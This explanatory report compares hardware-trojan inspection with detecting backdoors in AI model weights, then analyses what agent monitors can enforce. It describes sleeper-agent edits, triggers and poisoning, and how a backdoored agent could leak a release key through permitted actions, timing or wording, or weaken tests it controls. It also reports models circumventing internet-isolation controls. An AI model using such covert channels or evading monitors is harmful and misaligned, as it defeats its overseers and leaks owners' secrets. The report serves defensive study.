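Sensors built into a chip can help detect tampering. *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain* describes a network of them that correctly classified every clean and tampered device in a test on chips made with a 28-nanometre process. The test used one benchmark trojan, so it isn't clear how small a change the sensors could detect. Becker and colleagues also warn that a foundry can tamper with the sensors.

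### Comparing photographs with the layout

A buyer can look for the trojan directly. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tried this on four chips, each from a finer manufacturing generation than the last. For each chip, a red team introduced ten small differences between the layout and the chip, either by adding a cell where the layout had only filler or by replacing one cell with another. To find them, a blue team ground and etched away the back of the chip to expose the cell layer, photographed that layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each cell with others that had the same label in the layout.

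| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

In total, Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms. Only about 7% of the 554 flagged cells were real changes, but a person can look at that many pictures in a day or so, and many of the false alarms were easy to explain, such as the 161 cells affected by dust or debris.

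Detection was weakest on the 28-nanometre chip, where the blue team missed three replaced cells. It missed no added cells on any chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested that better microscopes or software might prevent such misses.

Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the same photographs to test this. They averaged up to 50 pictures of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright dots. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cell types had identical via patterns but different functions. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre chip had none. Typically, one cell in a pair gave the opposite output to the other. So some cells look alike from this side, and sharper pictures of the same features wouldn't distinguish them.

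To show that such swaps matter, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the processor's privilege check always succeed, so any program could do what only the operating system should. They simulated the chip rather than manufacturing it, and used the existing photographs to judge what an inspector would see. This trojan has no trigger, so testing whether an ordinary program could reach protected memory would reveal it. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

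Their work also helps defenders. A new detector based on via positions found all of the red team's original changes, including the three that the blue team had missed, and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. A designer who knows which cells look alike can also avoid using them, with little effect on the chip's size or speed. This is possible because the designer chooses the parts before anybody can tamper with them.

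Photographing a chip destroys it, so the buyer can examine only a sample of the batch. If the foundry altered the layout for every chip, examining one is enough. If somebody slipped in tampered chips that make up 1% of the shipment, a random sample of ten has only a 1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% chance of including one.

### Trojans built to escape inspection

Becker and colleagues designed a trojan that alters only a chip's doping, the treatment that determines how each region of a transistor conducts. It adds no parts and changes no wires. Their main target was a design based on the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which produces 128-bit numbers for use as cryptographic keys. Finding such a number would normally take up to 2^128 guesses. The trojan reduces this to 2^n, where the attacker chooses n in advance. For n = 32, that is about 4 billion guesses, few enough for an ordinary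 computer. The generator still passed its self-test and a standard set of statistical tests, because its output looked random to anyone who didn't know the secret.

They expected this trojan to escape optical inspection and comparison with golden chips. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, using a chip built on the same principle, that the doping is visible with an electron microscope or a focused ion beam. The disagreement is now mostly about cost, since Dorschel and colleagues still consider imaging a whole chip this way expensive and difficult.

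*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a trade-off for attackers. A more elaborate trigger is harder to set off by accident in testing, but it normally takes more circuitry, which is easier to find by inspection. Doping trojans, for example, are very hard to see but can't easily include a complicated trigger. Yang and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off with a trojan made of a single added gate. It collects a little electric charge each time a certain wire switches. In normal use the charge leaks away, but a program written for the purpose can switch the wire fast enough to build up the charge, and then gains full control of the processor. When the researchers had the chip manufactured, the attack worked, and none of the benchmark programs they ran set it off.

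A single added gate is far too small for Agrawal's fingerprints to detect. Photography would probably work better, because the gate fills a space that is empty in the layout, and Puschner's blue team found every added cell. Designers can also try to make layouts harder to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams totalling 23 designers hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process against three attackers, but even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

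No single inspection catches all of these trojans. But an inspector with the layout, a good microscope and enough money can find most of the published ones, and the attacker has to guess which methods the inspector will use. (Other engineers try to keep triggers from reaching a trojan at all, which doesn't require finding it.)

### Lazarus

Weights are in some ways much easier to inspect than chips. A buyer can copy the file, read every number in it exactly and repeat any test without destroying anything. But an attacker's change to them can be very small. On 10 November 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* announced Lazarus, a backdoor that needs changes to fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is a small unit of the network with its own group of weights, and a model with 8 billion weights can have more than 12,000 neurons in one layer.

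Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *Lazare, veni foras* that an AI agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.5, discovered the vulnerability behind their attack on its own in February 2026. Microsoft shared it with security teams at other organisations, and the researchers spent the following months developing the attack and looking for defences. The attacker needs write access to the weights but doesn't need to control the harness or retrain the model.

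Zeng and colleagues tested triggers in the user's request and triggers that appear later in the agent's work, for example in a command's output. The table gives results for the later triggers. Its last column is the share of triggered test sessions in which the model predicted the complete payload.

| Model | Neurons edited | Example sessions used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
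| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

The attack also worked on a third model, Gemma-4-31B. The payload never appeared in sessions without the trigger. The 8B model had 2,169 such sessions, so its true rate of false triggers is probably below about 0.14%.

Zeng and colleagues compared the original Qwen model with two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger, on benchmark tasks that didn't contain the trigger, and found that scores hardly changed.

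| Version | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.7% | 65.8% | 46.6% |
| Edited, trigger in request | 57.5% | 65.4% | 42.0% |
| Edited, trigger found during work | 60.4% | 65.8% | 42.0% |

The largest gap is on Terminal-Bench, with 37 of 88 tasks solved instead of 41 and one attempt at each. This could easily be luck. By contrast, Zhan and colleagues' backdoor made their 30B model lose most of its score.

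The 98.8% success rate and the benchmark scores come from different models, so they don't show that any one model was both almost perfectly backdoored and unchanged on benchmarks. The researchers also measured the success rates on recorded sessions, giving the model each part of the payload in turn and checking whether it predicted the next part. That is easier than producing the whole payload in a live session. The payload in the main tests only printed a harmless message. Success also varied by harness. Zeng and colleagues tried to make one edit of the Qwen model produce a command in several harnesses' formats. It succeeded 26% and 75% of the time in two harnesses whose formats they had used to prepare the edit, and 40% of the time in one whose format they hadn't.

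None of this would reassure the software company much. Its usual test, a benchmark run before deployment, would probably have passed the model.

### Finding the edited neurons

Zeng and colleagues then tried to detect their own attack without a clean reference. They collected 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones, and gave them one at a time to two AI auditors, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each auditor had up to two hours to examine the weights and run the model. It had no information about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit, and had to answer "tampered", "clean" or "undetermined".

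| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra flagged only one of the 103 clean checkpoints, and Opus flagged only two. But neither auditor is very useful to a buyer who wants clearance to use a model. Astra abstained on almost every clean checkpoint and never called anything clean. Opus cleared most of the clean checkpoints, but it also cleared 47 of the edited ones.

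The researchers also built a fixed test that doesn't need an AI auditor each time. For each checkpoint, it computes five measures of how unusual the most suspicious neurons are compared with others in the same layer. Two of the measures came from studying how the AI auditors had recognised edits, and three from the way the attack works. A simple statistical model, trained on 151 of the checkpoints, turns the five measures into a probability that somebody has edited the weights. On the remaining 66 checkpoints, it flagged 91.4% of the edited ones and 9.7% of the clean ones. Each measure on its own either missed more edits or raised more false alarms.

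The percentages come from small samples, with 32 of 35 edited checkpoints detected and 3 of 31 clean ones falsely flagged. So the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%, and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 2% to 26%.

A bigger limitation is that all 114 edited checkpoints contain the same kind of attack on only three base models. The researchers produced most of them while adjusting the attack's settings. They then divided the checkpoints at random between training and testing, so nearly every edited checkpoint in the test had close variants in the training data. The detector may do worse on a different base model, and it may fail against an attacker who knows which measures it uses and designs the edit to keep them normal. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one family of edits.

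### What a flag or a pass is worth

Even if the 91.4% and 9.7% figures are exactly right, a flag is weak evidence when tampering is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 checkpoints on a model hub has such an edit, and the hub runs the detector on 100,000 checkpoints.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 91 | 9 | 100 |
| Clean | 9,668 | 90,232 | 99,900 |

Of the 9,759 flagged checkpoints, 91 are edited, so a hub that removed every flagged checkpoint would discard about 100 clean ones for each edited one.

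The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which says how much a test should change the odds:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if edited ÷ chance if clean).

A flag multiplies the odds of tampering by 0.914 ÷ 0.097, or about 9.4, and a pass multiplies them by 0.086 ÷ 0.903, or about 0.095. A pass therefore lowers odds of one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000.

A buyer who already has reason to suspect tampering should draw a different conclusion from the same result. Suppose the software company finds a checkpoint from an unknown publisher and thinks there is a 10% chance somebody has edited it. A flag raises this to 51%, and the company should find another checkpoint. A pass lowers it to about 1%, which may still be too high for an agent that can publish releases.

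A flag from Astra is stronger evidence than a flag from the detector. If the initial probability of tampering is one in 1,000, a flag from Astra raises it to about 7%, though this estimate is very rough because it rests on a single false alarm. Flags from both would raise it to about 42% if their errors were independent, which they probably aren't, since both look for unusual neurons in the same weights.

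In Puschner and colleagues' study, too, only about 7% of the flagged cells were real changes. The false alarms caused little trouble because a person could look at each picture and see a speck of dust. The owner of a flagged model has to find out what the suspicious neurons do, which takes longer and may not give an answer.

All these calculations concern edits like Lazarus. Passing the detector's test barely changes the odds that a model carries a backdoor from poisoned training data, because the detector wasn't built or tested to find such backdoors.

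### Backdoors learned in training

In February 2026, Microsoft described a scanner for backdoors that a model learned from poisoned data. It relies on three differences between backdoored and clean models:

- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt. The model attends to the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its output becomes much less random, because it is about to produce a fixed response.
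- Backdoored models tend to repeat their poisoned training examples. If one prompts a model with the special markers that normally separate the parts of a conversation, it may output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.
- Triggers are fuzzy. Part of the trigger, or a corrupted version, often sets off the backdoor too, so a search only has to come close.

The scanner first collects text that the model has memorised. It then picks out suspicious phrases, scores them by the three differences, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload in advance. Drawing candidates from the memorised text also makes rare triggers easier to find.

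Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and reports that it was effective, with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. A backdoor that makes a coding agent write subtly insecure code, in a different way each time, is harder to find, and the controls outside the model are also weakest against that payload. The scanner needs access to the weights, so it can't check a model that a supplier offers only over the internet.

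A scanner for poisoned data can miss an edit made directly in the weights. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports this result for a similar test, which looks for leaked training text. The attacker's phrase appeared in 31 of 39 outputs from a model that had learned its backdoor from poisoned examples, but in none from a model with directly edited weights. These are only two models, but the result makes sense because an edited model may never have trained on poisoned text that it could repeat.

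Tanveer also built a scanner that tries rare and special tokens as possible triggers, places them in conversations, and checks whether the model responds with something like a command. It doesn't run the commands. In a trial on 22 models, the verdicts were:

| Models | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 without | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner didn't label any clean model as backdoored, but it didn't clear any of them either. Every clean model had some odd feature, often an unusual response to a rare token, and ended up in the same category as the backdoor that the scanner couldn't confirm. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using these same models, so it may well do worse on new ones.

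The four positive verdicts are still better evidence than a high score from a statistical detector, because each came with an input and the suspicious output it produced. In one case, the scanner recovered a token that made the model request a Windows program. Anyone can check this finding by entering the token. No similar check exists for a "clean" verdict, because a tester can't try every input.

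### The clean reference

Most of the chip inspections work because the inspector has a clean reference. Tanveer shows that a clean reference can also reveal tampering with weights. A backdoor in a small model called Phi-2 changed about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight ordinary prompts, the backdoored model always ranked the same next token first as the original did, and its probabilities hardly differed. But subtracting the original weights from the altered ones made the change obvious.

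The comparison works like this. Let W be the suspect weights and W₀ the reference, and let dᵢ be the size of the difference W − W₀ in row i of a table of weights (a row often belongs to one neuron). If μ is the average of these sizes and σ their standard deviation, then

zᵢ = (dᵢ − μ) / σ

measures how far row i stands out from the others. Tanveer flags rows with z above 3. For the altered Phi-2, the largest z was 226.

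If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy, the buyer can skip this calculation, compare hashes, and reject the model if they differ. Checking is harder when somebody has legitimately fine-tuned the model, because thousands of rows have changed and the buyer has to decide which changes are innocent. A threshold of 3 is very low for this purpose. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 16 of 12,000 rows would exceed it by chance.

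Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing a model with its declared base, the model its publisher says it started from. They expect honest fine-tuning to change many weights slightly and an edit like Lazarus to change a few weights a lot. Tanveer's comparison of three variants of one Llama model partly supports this.

| Variant | Tables of weights changed | Largest z |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit with a backdoor | 3 | 20.4 |
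| Fine-tune with a backdoor | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.1 |

The direct edit stands out because it affects so few tables, but the malicious fine-tune looks almost exactly like the harmless one, and all three exceed the threshold. Comparing weights with a declared base therefore works well for catching somebody who altered a few neurons and claims to have changed nothing else, but poorly for judging a fine-tune. An attacker could also make a direct edit and then fine-tune the model a little to make the edit harder to pick out among the other changes.

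A chip inspector has a much better reference than a model inspector. Chips are hard to photograph accurately, but a layout specifies which cell belongs at each position. The expected number of differences from the layout is therefore zero, and any difference is either an error in the photograph or a change to the chip. A model inspector can read every weight exactly but has no such layout, because nobody designed each neuron for a purpose and an inspector can't tell from the training data what any particular weight should be.

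The reference must also be free of tampering. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout contained no trojan, because their method would accept one that was already in the design. Similarly, comparing weights with the declared base can't reveal a backdoor inherited from that base. An inspector can check a chip's reference by examining the engineers' design, but weights have no comparable design to examine.

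Comparing a model's weights with a trusted copy is most useful to the developer, who can save the weights at the end of training and check them against the version about to be released. This would reveal edits an insider made in between. A buyer can compare a repackaged copy with the official release, but that doesn't show whether the official release was itself tampered with.

### What the company could do

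The software company should inspect a downloaded model before giving it shell access, since inspection takes few resources. It could start with a widely used official release and compare any repackaged version with it. It could then run a detector for edited neurons and a scanner for poisoned data, since each may find backdoors that the other misses. If a scanner recovers a working trigger, the company should reject the model. If a detector only gives a high score, the company can choose another model or inspect this one more closely, without having to decide whether the publisher is guilty.

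If an inspection finds nothing, the company still has to decide how much access to give the agent in light of the remaining risk. Zeng and colleagues advise buyers to treat audits as "evidence, not guarantees" and to limit the agent's permissions as well. Microsoft likewise recommends its scanner as one of several defences. So even the people who build these tools don't think a pass justifies removing the controls around the model. Cryptographers have also proved that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no efficient test can detect. After a pass, the company could reasonably let the agent edit a throwaway copy of its repository overnight, but the pass wouldn't be a good reason to give the agent the release key.

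## Which harms a rule about actions can exclude

If a clean inspection can't justify giving an agent the release key, the rules around the agent have to prevent the worst harms. Supporters and critics of enforcement agree that a well-built monitor can hold an agent to a list of permitted actions, but they disagree about how much harm that prevents. A rule can forbid the action an agent needs to delete the company's repository, but the agent may be able to leak a secret a few bits at a time, or write one weak line of code, using only permitted actions.

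### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what a monitor can achieve if it watches a program step by step and stops it before a forbidden step. Such a monitor has three limits:

- It sees only one execution (the sequence of steps in a single run), so it must judge that execution by itself.
- It can't see the future. If the steps so far break the rule, it has to stop the program, even if a later step would have put things right.
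- If it rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps.

Schneider proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties. In this technical sense, a safety property is a rule that, once broken at some step, stays broken whatever happens next. Let G be the set of executions that obey the rule. For any execution σ outside G, there is a number i such that no continuation of the first i steps of σ is in G.

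The company's network limit is a safety property, because the first connection to a third site breaks it. A rule of this kind can also depend on what happened earlier. One of Schneider's examples forbids sending any message after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "has not read" and "has read", and it blocks all sending in the second.

Now suppose the company wants every cloud machine that its agent rents to be shut down eventually. The agent might always shut a machine down in the next step, so the monitor never reaches a point where the rule is definitely broken. A one-hour deadline would create such a point, but the monitor couldn't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the agent is stopped. A deadline of 500 agent steps is enforceable, because a stopped agent takes no more steps, but the machine then keeps running and the company keeps paying for it. A better solution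 is a separate program that shuts the machines down.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this analysis to gates that decide on an agent's tool calls before they run. Its example is an assistant that sends emails and transfers money.

| Rule | Can the gate enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Transfers to one recipient never exceed a daily cap | Yes, with a running total for each recipient and day |
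| After the user revokes access, the assistant sends nothing | Yes |
| No personal data goes to a recipient outside an approved list | Only as reliably as some judge can recognise personal data |
| A confirmation eventually follows every payment | No, because the gate can't take a payment back |

A gate could stop unconfirmed payments by blocking all payments, but it would then also block those that a confirmation would have followed.

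Monitors can enforce elaborate rules about whole runs. *VIGIL* (2026), for instance, handles rules that require one action to come before another. But the agent may control the facts a rule depends on. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that rules that draw finer distinctions depend on content an attacker can write into. Suppose the company's agent may request a release only after the tests pass. The agent can edit the tests, so a backdoored model can weaken them until they pass. Enforcing the rule would then give the company almost no protection, unless the rule counts only tests the agent can't change.

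Schneider adds that a rule against sending works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send, some of which may be buried deep in the system. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, October 2026) reported that a backdoored model leaked a secret through the one network service left open to it, and that restricting this service stopped the leak.

### Why secrecy depends on other runs

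Suppose the agent downloads package A and then package B, and the rules permit either order. If the agent would have chosen the other order for a different release key, an observer who knows this learns something about the key. The log doesn't reveal this leak because it records only what the agent did with the key it had.

The rule the company wants is that nothing outsiders see depends on the secret. For a system without randomness, it says that for any two possible runs t and t′,

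public(t) = public(t′) ⇒ seen(t) = seen(t′),

where public(t) stands for the inputs that aren't secret and seen(t) for everything outsiders observe. Computer scientists call this noninterference. It isn't a safety property, because it compares runs, and a monitor watches only one.

Clarkson and Schneider named rules of this wider kind in *Hyperproperties* (2009) and gave a small example. One program freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever h is, so they don't depend on the secret. A second program always outputs h. Every run of the second is also a possible run of the first, so a monitor that accepts every run of the first must accept every run of the second, even though the second program leaks the secret each time.

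*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. In its example, a scheduling assistant may reveal when a user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers Tuesday in one run and Thursday in another, although the same times are free in both. If the choice depends on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, the assistant has leaked the reason, even though either offer would look fine on its own.

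Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor which looks at one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any leak of this kind. The rule compares runs, and a single run always agrees with itself, so it complies and flagging it would be a false alarm. A more intelligent monitor doesn't help, because the information it needs is in a run it can't see. When the researchers showed nine language models the actions one at a time, the models approved almost all of them, but they flagged the leak when they saw both runs together. None of the six agent guardrails in their survey compares runs.

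A monitor can still stop some harms that build up over several actions. In another test, an agent made disclosures that together exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that tracked the combination eliminated the problem, and it needed only information from within a single run.

It takes many runs to get statistical evidence of a leak by comparing them, because language models choose their outputs partly at random and two runs can differ by chance. If the model has a backdoor, the comparison would also have to include its trigger.

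A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that guarantees secrecy. It could forbid the agent to send anything after reading a secret, as in Schneider's example, but this works only if the monitor also blocks indirect ways of sending. FIDES's labels are less restrictive, since they let data go to people who are allowed to read it. Both rules also block some messages that would have revealed nothing. If the company treats its whole repository as secret, a ban on sending would stop the agent from downloading a package once it had opened a single file. The company would soon make exceptions, and the agent could leak secrets through each one.

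Pandey and colleagues point to running a separate execution for each level of secrecy as an established way to enforce noninterference exactly. The company could give one copy of the agent network access and a dummy key, and another copy the real key but no way to send data out. Even a fully hostile model in the first copy couldn't leak the real key, because that copy never receives it. The two copies must not be able to communicate, and running both roughly doubles the computation. The method also fails when the agent has to send something that depends on the secret.

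### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can give confidential data to somebody else's program and be sure the program passes none of it to the program's owner. He assumed that the system already blocks unauthorised access to files, then looked for ways the program could still leak data.

The program could write the data to a file that its owner reads later. It could also leak data through a legitimate output. For example, if it bills the customer and its owner gets a copy of the bill, it can encode data in the amount. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of the bill would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

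The program can also pass information without producing any output. It can alternate between heavy computation and disk access, and a second program on the same machine can detect the pattern from how fast the machine responds. This is a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* explains that such a channel is typically a side effect of the trusted computing base working properly. So even a bug-free operating system and monitor can leave some covert channels open.

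Lampson's simplest remedy was total isolation, in which the program may not call any other program. He called this "quite impractical", because even reading a file or waiting for the disk can reveal something. Another remedy, masking, lets the customer decide everything the program puts into its legitimate outputs and covert channels. For example, the customer would work out the bill in advance, and the system might slow the program down to hide its workload. Since masking can take a lot of resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much information the channels can carry instead, which takes fewer resources, if the customer can tolerate a small leak.

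The software company is in much the same position as Lampson's customer. Its agent has to download packages and propose changes, so the company can't isolate it completely and needs to know how fast a secret could leak.

### How many actions it takes to leak a key

Suppose the agent has read the 256-bit release key, and at each step it can choose freely among 16 permitted actions. Somebody outside sees which action it chose. There are 2^4 = 16 choices, so each one can carry log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The whole key needs

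256 ÷ 4 = 64 actions.

Each of the 64 actions is on the permitted list, and none contains a recognisable piece of the key. In general, leaking a K-bit secret takes at least K / log₂ N actions if each action is chosen from N options. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) uses the same reasoning to limit leaks from a language model. If a fixed checker accepts only messages from a set D, each message carries at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, where the extra 1 counts a refusal.

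The calculation assumes that the observer sees every action in order. Companies can often prevent that, but the timing of actions can leak more information. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, defines a timing channel as one that transmits information by when something happens. If the agent can also choose among 60 distinguishable seconds for each action, it has 16 × 60 = 960 choices, or about 9.9 bits, and needs only 26 actions. The agent may not need to send the whole key either. After 50 actions with only the original 16 choices each, 56 bits remain unknown, and a thousand machines that each test a billion keys per second could try every possibility in about 20 hours.

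The company can lower the rate in several ways. The table shows how many actions the agent would need to leak the whole key if the observer learns nothing from their timing.

| Arrangement | Information carried | Actions needed | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 choices | 4 bits per action | 64 | None |
| 2 choices | 1 bit per action | 256 | The agent can't use a library that nobody anticipated |
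| 16 choices, sent in sorted batches of 64 | About 52 bits per batch | About 320 | The agent waits for each batch before it can use the results |
| Key kept out of the agent's reach | 0 bits of the key | No number is enough | Somebody has to run a separate release service |

Sorting helps because it destroys the order, so the observer learns only how many times each of the 16 actions occurs in the batch. There are C(79, 15) possible sets of counts, or about 2^52, compared with 2^256 possible sequences. If each batch goes out at a fixed time, the agent can't use timing either. Batching is a serious drawback for a coding agent, which often needs the result of one download before it can decide on the next.

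Fixed formats matter most for text. A message with 256 places where either of two wordings would work can carry the entire key and still read naturally. If the agent must choose one of 16 standard descriptions for each change, the description carries only 4 bits, but reviewers lose an explanation that might have helped them understand the change. A company that publishes the code its agent writes can't lower the rate much by standardizing the descriptions, because code is also text with many equivalent wordings.

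The company could also keep count of how many bits might have leaked. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) argues that any claim about a covert channel is a claim about its capacity and needs a number. Its monitor keeps a ledger of capacity, which limits even leaks in encodings the monitor doesn't recognise. If each outward action can leak up to 4 bits, replacing the release key after every 16 such actions would limit the leak to 64 bits of any one key, leaving at least 192 bits unknown. This works only if the count includes every channel, and replacing keys so often needs automation that the agent has no access to.

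Limits on the leak rate protect large secrets much better than small ones. A megabyte of source code is about 8 million bits, so leaking it uncompressed at 4 bits per action would take 2 million actions. A key is so short that slowing the leak isn't enough, which is another reason to leave it with the release service. The agent still has to read the source code, so a low rate is useful there, although one important fact about the code, such as the location of a security hole, may leak in a few actions.

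### Harm through permitted actions

Lampson noted that a confined program can also harm its customer by not doing the job properly, and saw no general technical solution "short of program certification". A leak usually leaves no sign, but bad work leaves the customer with the incorrect output as evidence. This is also true of a backdoored agent's bad work, but the evidence helps only if somebody checks the output.

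*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee whose agent emails contracts to a vendor and accidentally includes confidential data that the vendor isn't authorised to receive. The agent is allowed to email this vendor, so a rule about recipients wouldn't prevent the mistake. A rule against confidential attachments would, but it needs a classifier to recognise which files are confidential, and such classifiers make errors.

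Suppose a monitor blocks anything with at least a 50% chance of being confidential. An outgoing message draws on two earlier ones, and a classifier puts their chances of being confidential at 45% and 25%. Both fall below the threshold, so the monitor lets the message through. But the chance that at least one is confidential is about 59% if the two are independent, since 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59, and it could be as high as 70% if they aren't. Solko-Breslin and colleagues compute an upper limit of this kind for the whole run, without assuming independence, and block the action if the limit is too high.

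Their limit is a sound bound on a probability, assuming that attackers can't influence the classifier's errors. But a backdoored model could influence them by rewording a file before the classifier reads it. Ray similarly finds that a judge's error rate on ordinary cases doesn't hold when an attacker changes what the judge sees. When the weights are untrustworthy, a rule that relies on a classifier therefore provides only evidence that a leak is less likely, even if the monitor always applies the rule.

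A wrong figure is harder to stop, because a rule about actions doesn't cover the figure. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes Enclawed, a commercial system that controls agents on supercomputers. It decides which simulations an agent may start and how many processors they may use, and it can pause or kill a running job. Metere, who works for the vendor, says "a wrong computation inside policy" is outside Enclawed's guarantees.

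Metere's own experiment shows that controlling agents' actions does not ensure that they report correct results. Sixteen agents, all using a small Gemma 4 model, each had to simulate a fluid at a different temperature and report its pressure. Four of them also received planted orders to start forbidden jobs. Over five runs, the system denied all 24 forbidden launches and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. Metere scored the answers in three of the runs, and in the best of these, only five of the 16 agents reported a pressure within 1% of the value in their own simulation's log.

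Some of the errors were obvious, such as a reported pressure of 2,606 when the logged value was 1.395. Others looked plausible, such as 0.650 instead of 0.759. In an earlier run with different instructions, 12 agents left out the temperature setting, so they simulated the default temperature but labelled the result with the one they had been assigned. These were unintentional mistakes by a small model, and larger models would probably make fewer. The designer of a backdoor could instead deliberately choose errors that look plausible.

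Metere advises operators who use such results for important decisions to fix the simulation's inputs themselves, run the job under an account the agent can't use, recompute each result from the simulation's own output, and independently verify any number that affects a decision. Most of these steps take place outside the monitor.

The software company's equivalent is a weak line of code, such as a missing check on the length of an input. Schneider's theorem doesn't rule out a monitor against this, because saving an insecure edit is a definite bad step, which makes "never save an insecure edit" a safety property. But the monitor can't reliably recognise an insecure edit, and no program can decide for every possible piece of code what it will do when it runs.

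The company can enforce a cruder rule that forbids the agent from editing the login and payment code. This guarantees that the agent adds no vulnerability to those files, but a careless call from another file may still expose them. Widening the ban reduces that risk but leaves the agent with less useful work to do, and this trade-off is the critics' strongest argument against enforcement.

### Faults in the enforcement code

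Even when a monitor can enforce a rule in theory, the code that enforces it may have bugs. That code is part of the trusted computing base, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge of their harness, so a bug in it can void the guarantee that the rule holds.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied how often this happens in OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on users' own computers. The project published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026, nearly six a day. The researchers recovered usable source code for 446 of them. Twelve were critical and 134 were high severity.

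The most common fault, with 77 cases, was authorisation bypass, in which a request gets through without the permission it needs. In 31 cases, a crafted file path could reach outside its intended folder. Another 16 involved incomplete lists of what to block, a mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse everything by default would avoid. Every part of the program runs with the user's full privileges, so nothing inside it confines a fault to the part where it occurs.

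Ordinary code scanners found few of these problems. Of 217 advisories held out for testing, one widely used scanner detected 21.7% and another 13.8%. Adding rules written for agents raised these figures to 66.8% and 75.1%. The scoring was generous, since any warning in a file that the developers later fixed counted as a detection. When the researchers ran the improved scanners on the current version of OpenClaw and checked 50 of the warnings by hand, only six were real problems.

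The high count partly reflects how many people were looking for faults, and the developers fixed the ones in the study. It also comes from one project whose harness does far more than enforce rules. The version the researchers scanned had 16,433 source files, which is far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that people be able to analyse the monitor completely. A small monitor outside the harness should have fewer faults, but it can still have some. Enclawed's gate, which exists only to enforce rules, briefly read a request for 64 parallel processes as a request for two. In another case, a change of folder could make it check one file while the supercomputer ran a different one. Metere reports that the developers fixed both faults.

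A backdoored model can use a bug only if its payload exploits it. An attacker who knows which harness the company uses could prepare a payload for a known bug, but installing updates promptly would block it. A more capable model might find a new bug by itself. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet. The company therefore can't assume that a bug is harmless just because nobody knew about it when the weights were made.

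One response is to prove the enforcement code correct, which is the aim of *Tether* (2026), a verified policy engine for monitoring agents. A proof can rule out errors such as Enclawed's misread number if the specification defines how to read that number, but it can't show that the company routed every network service through the engine.

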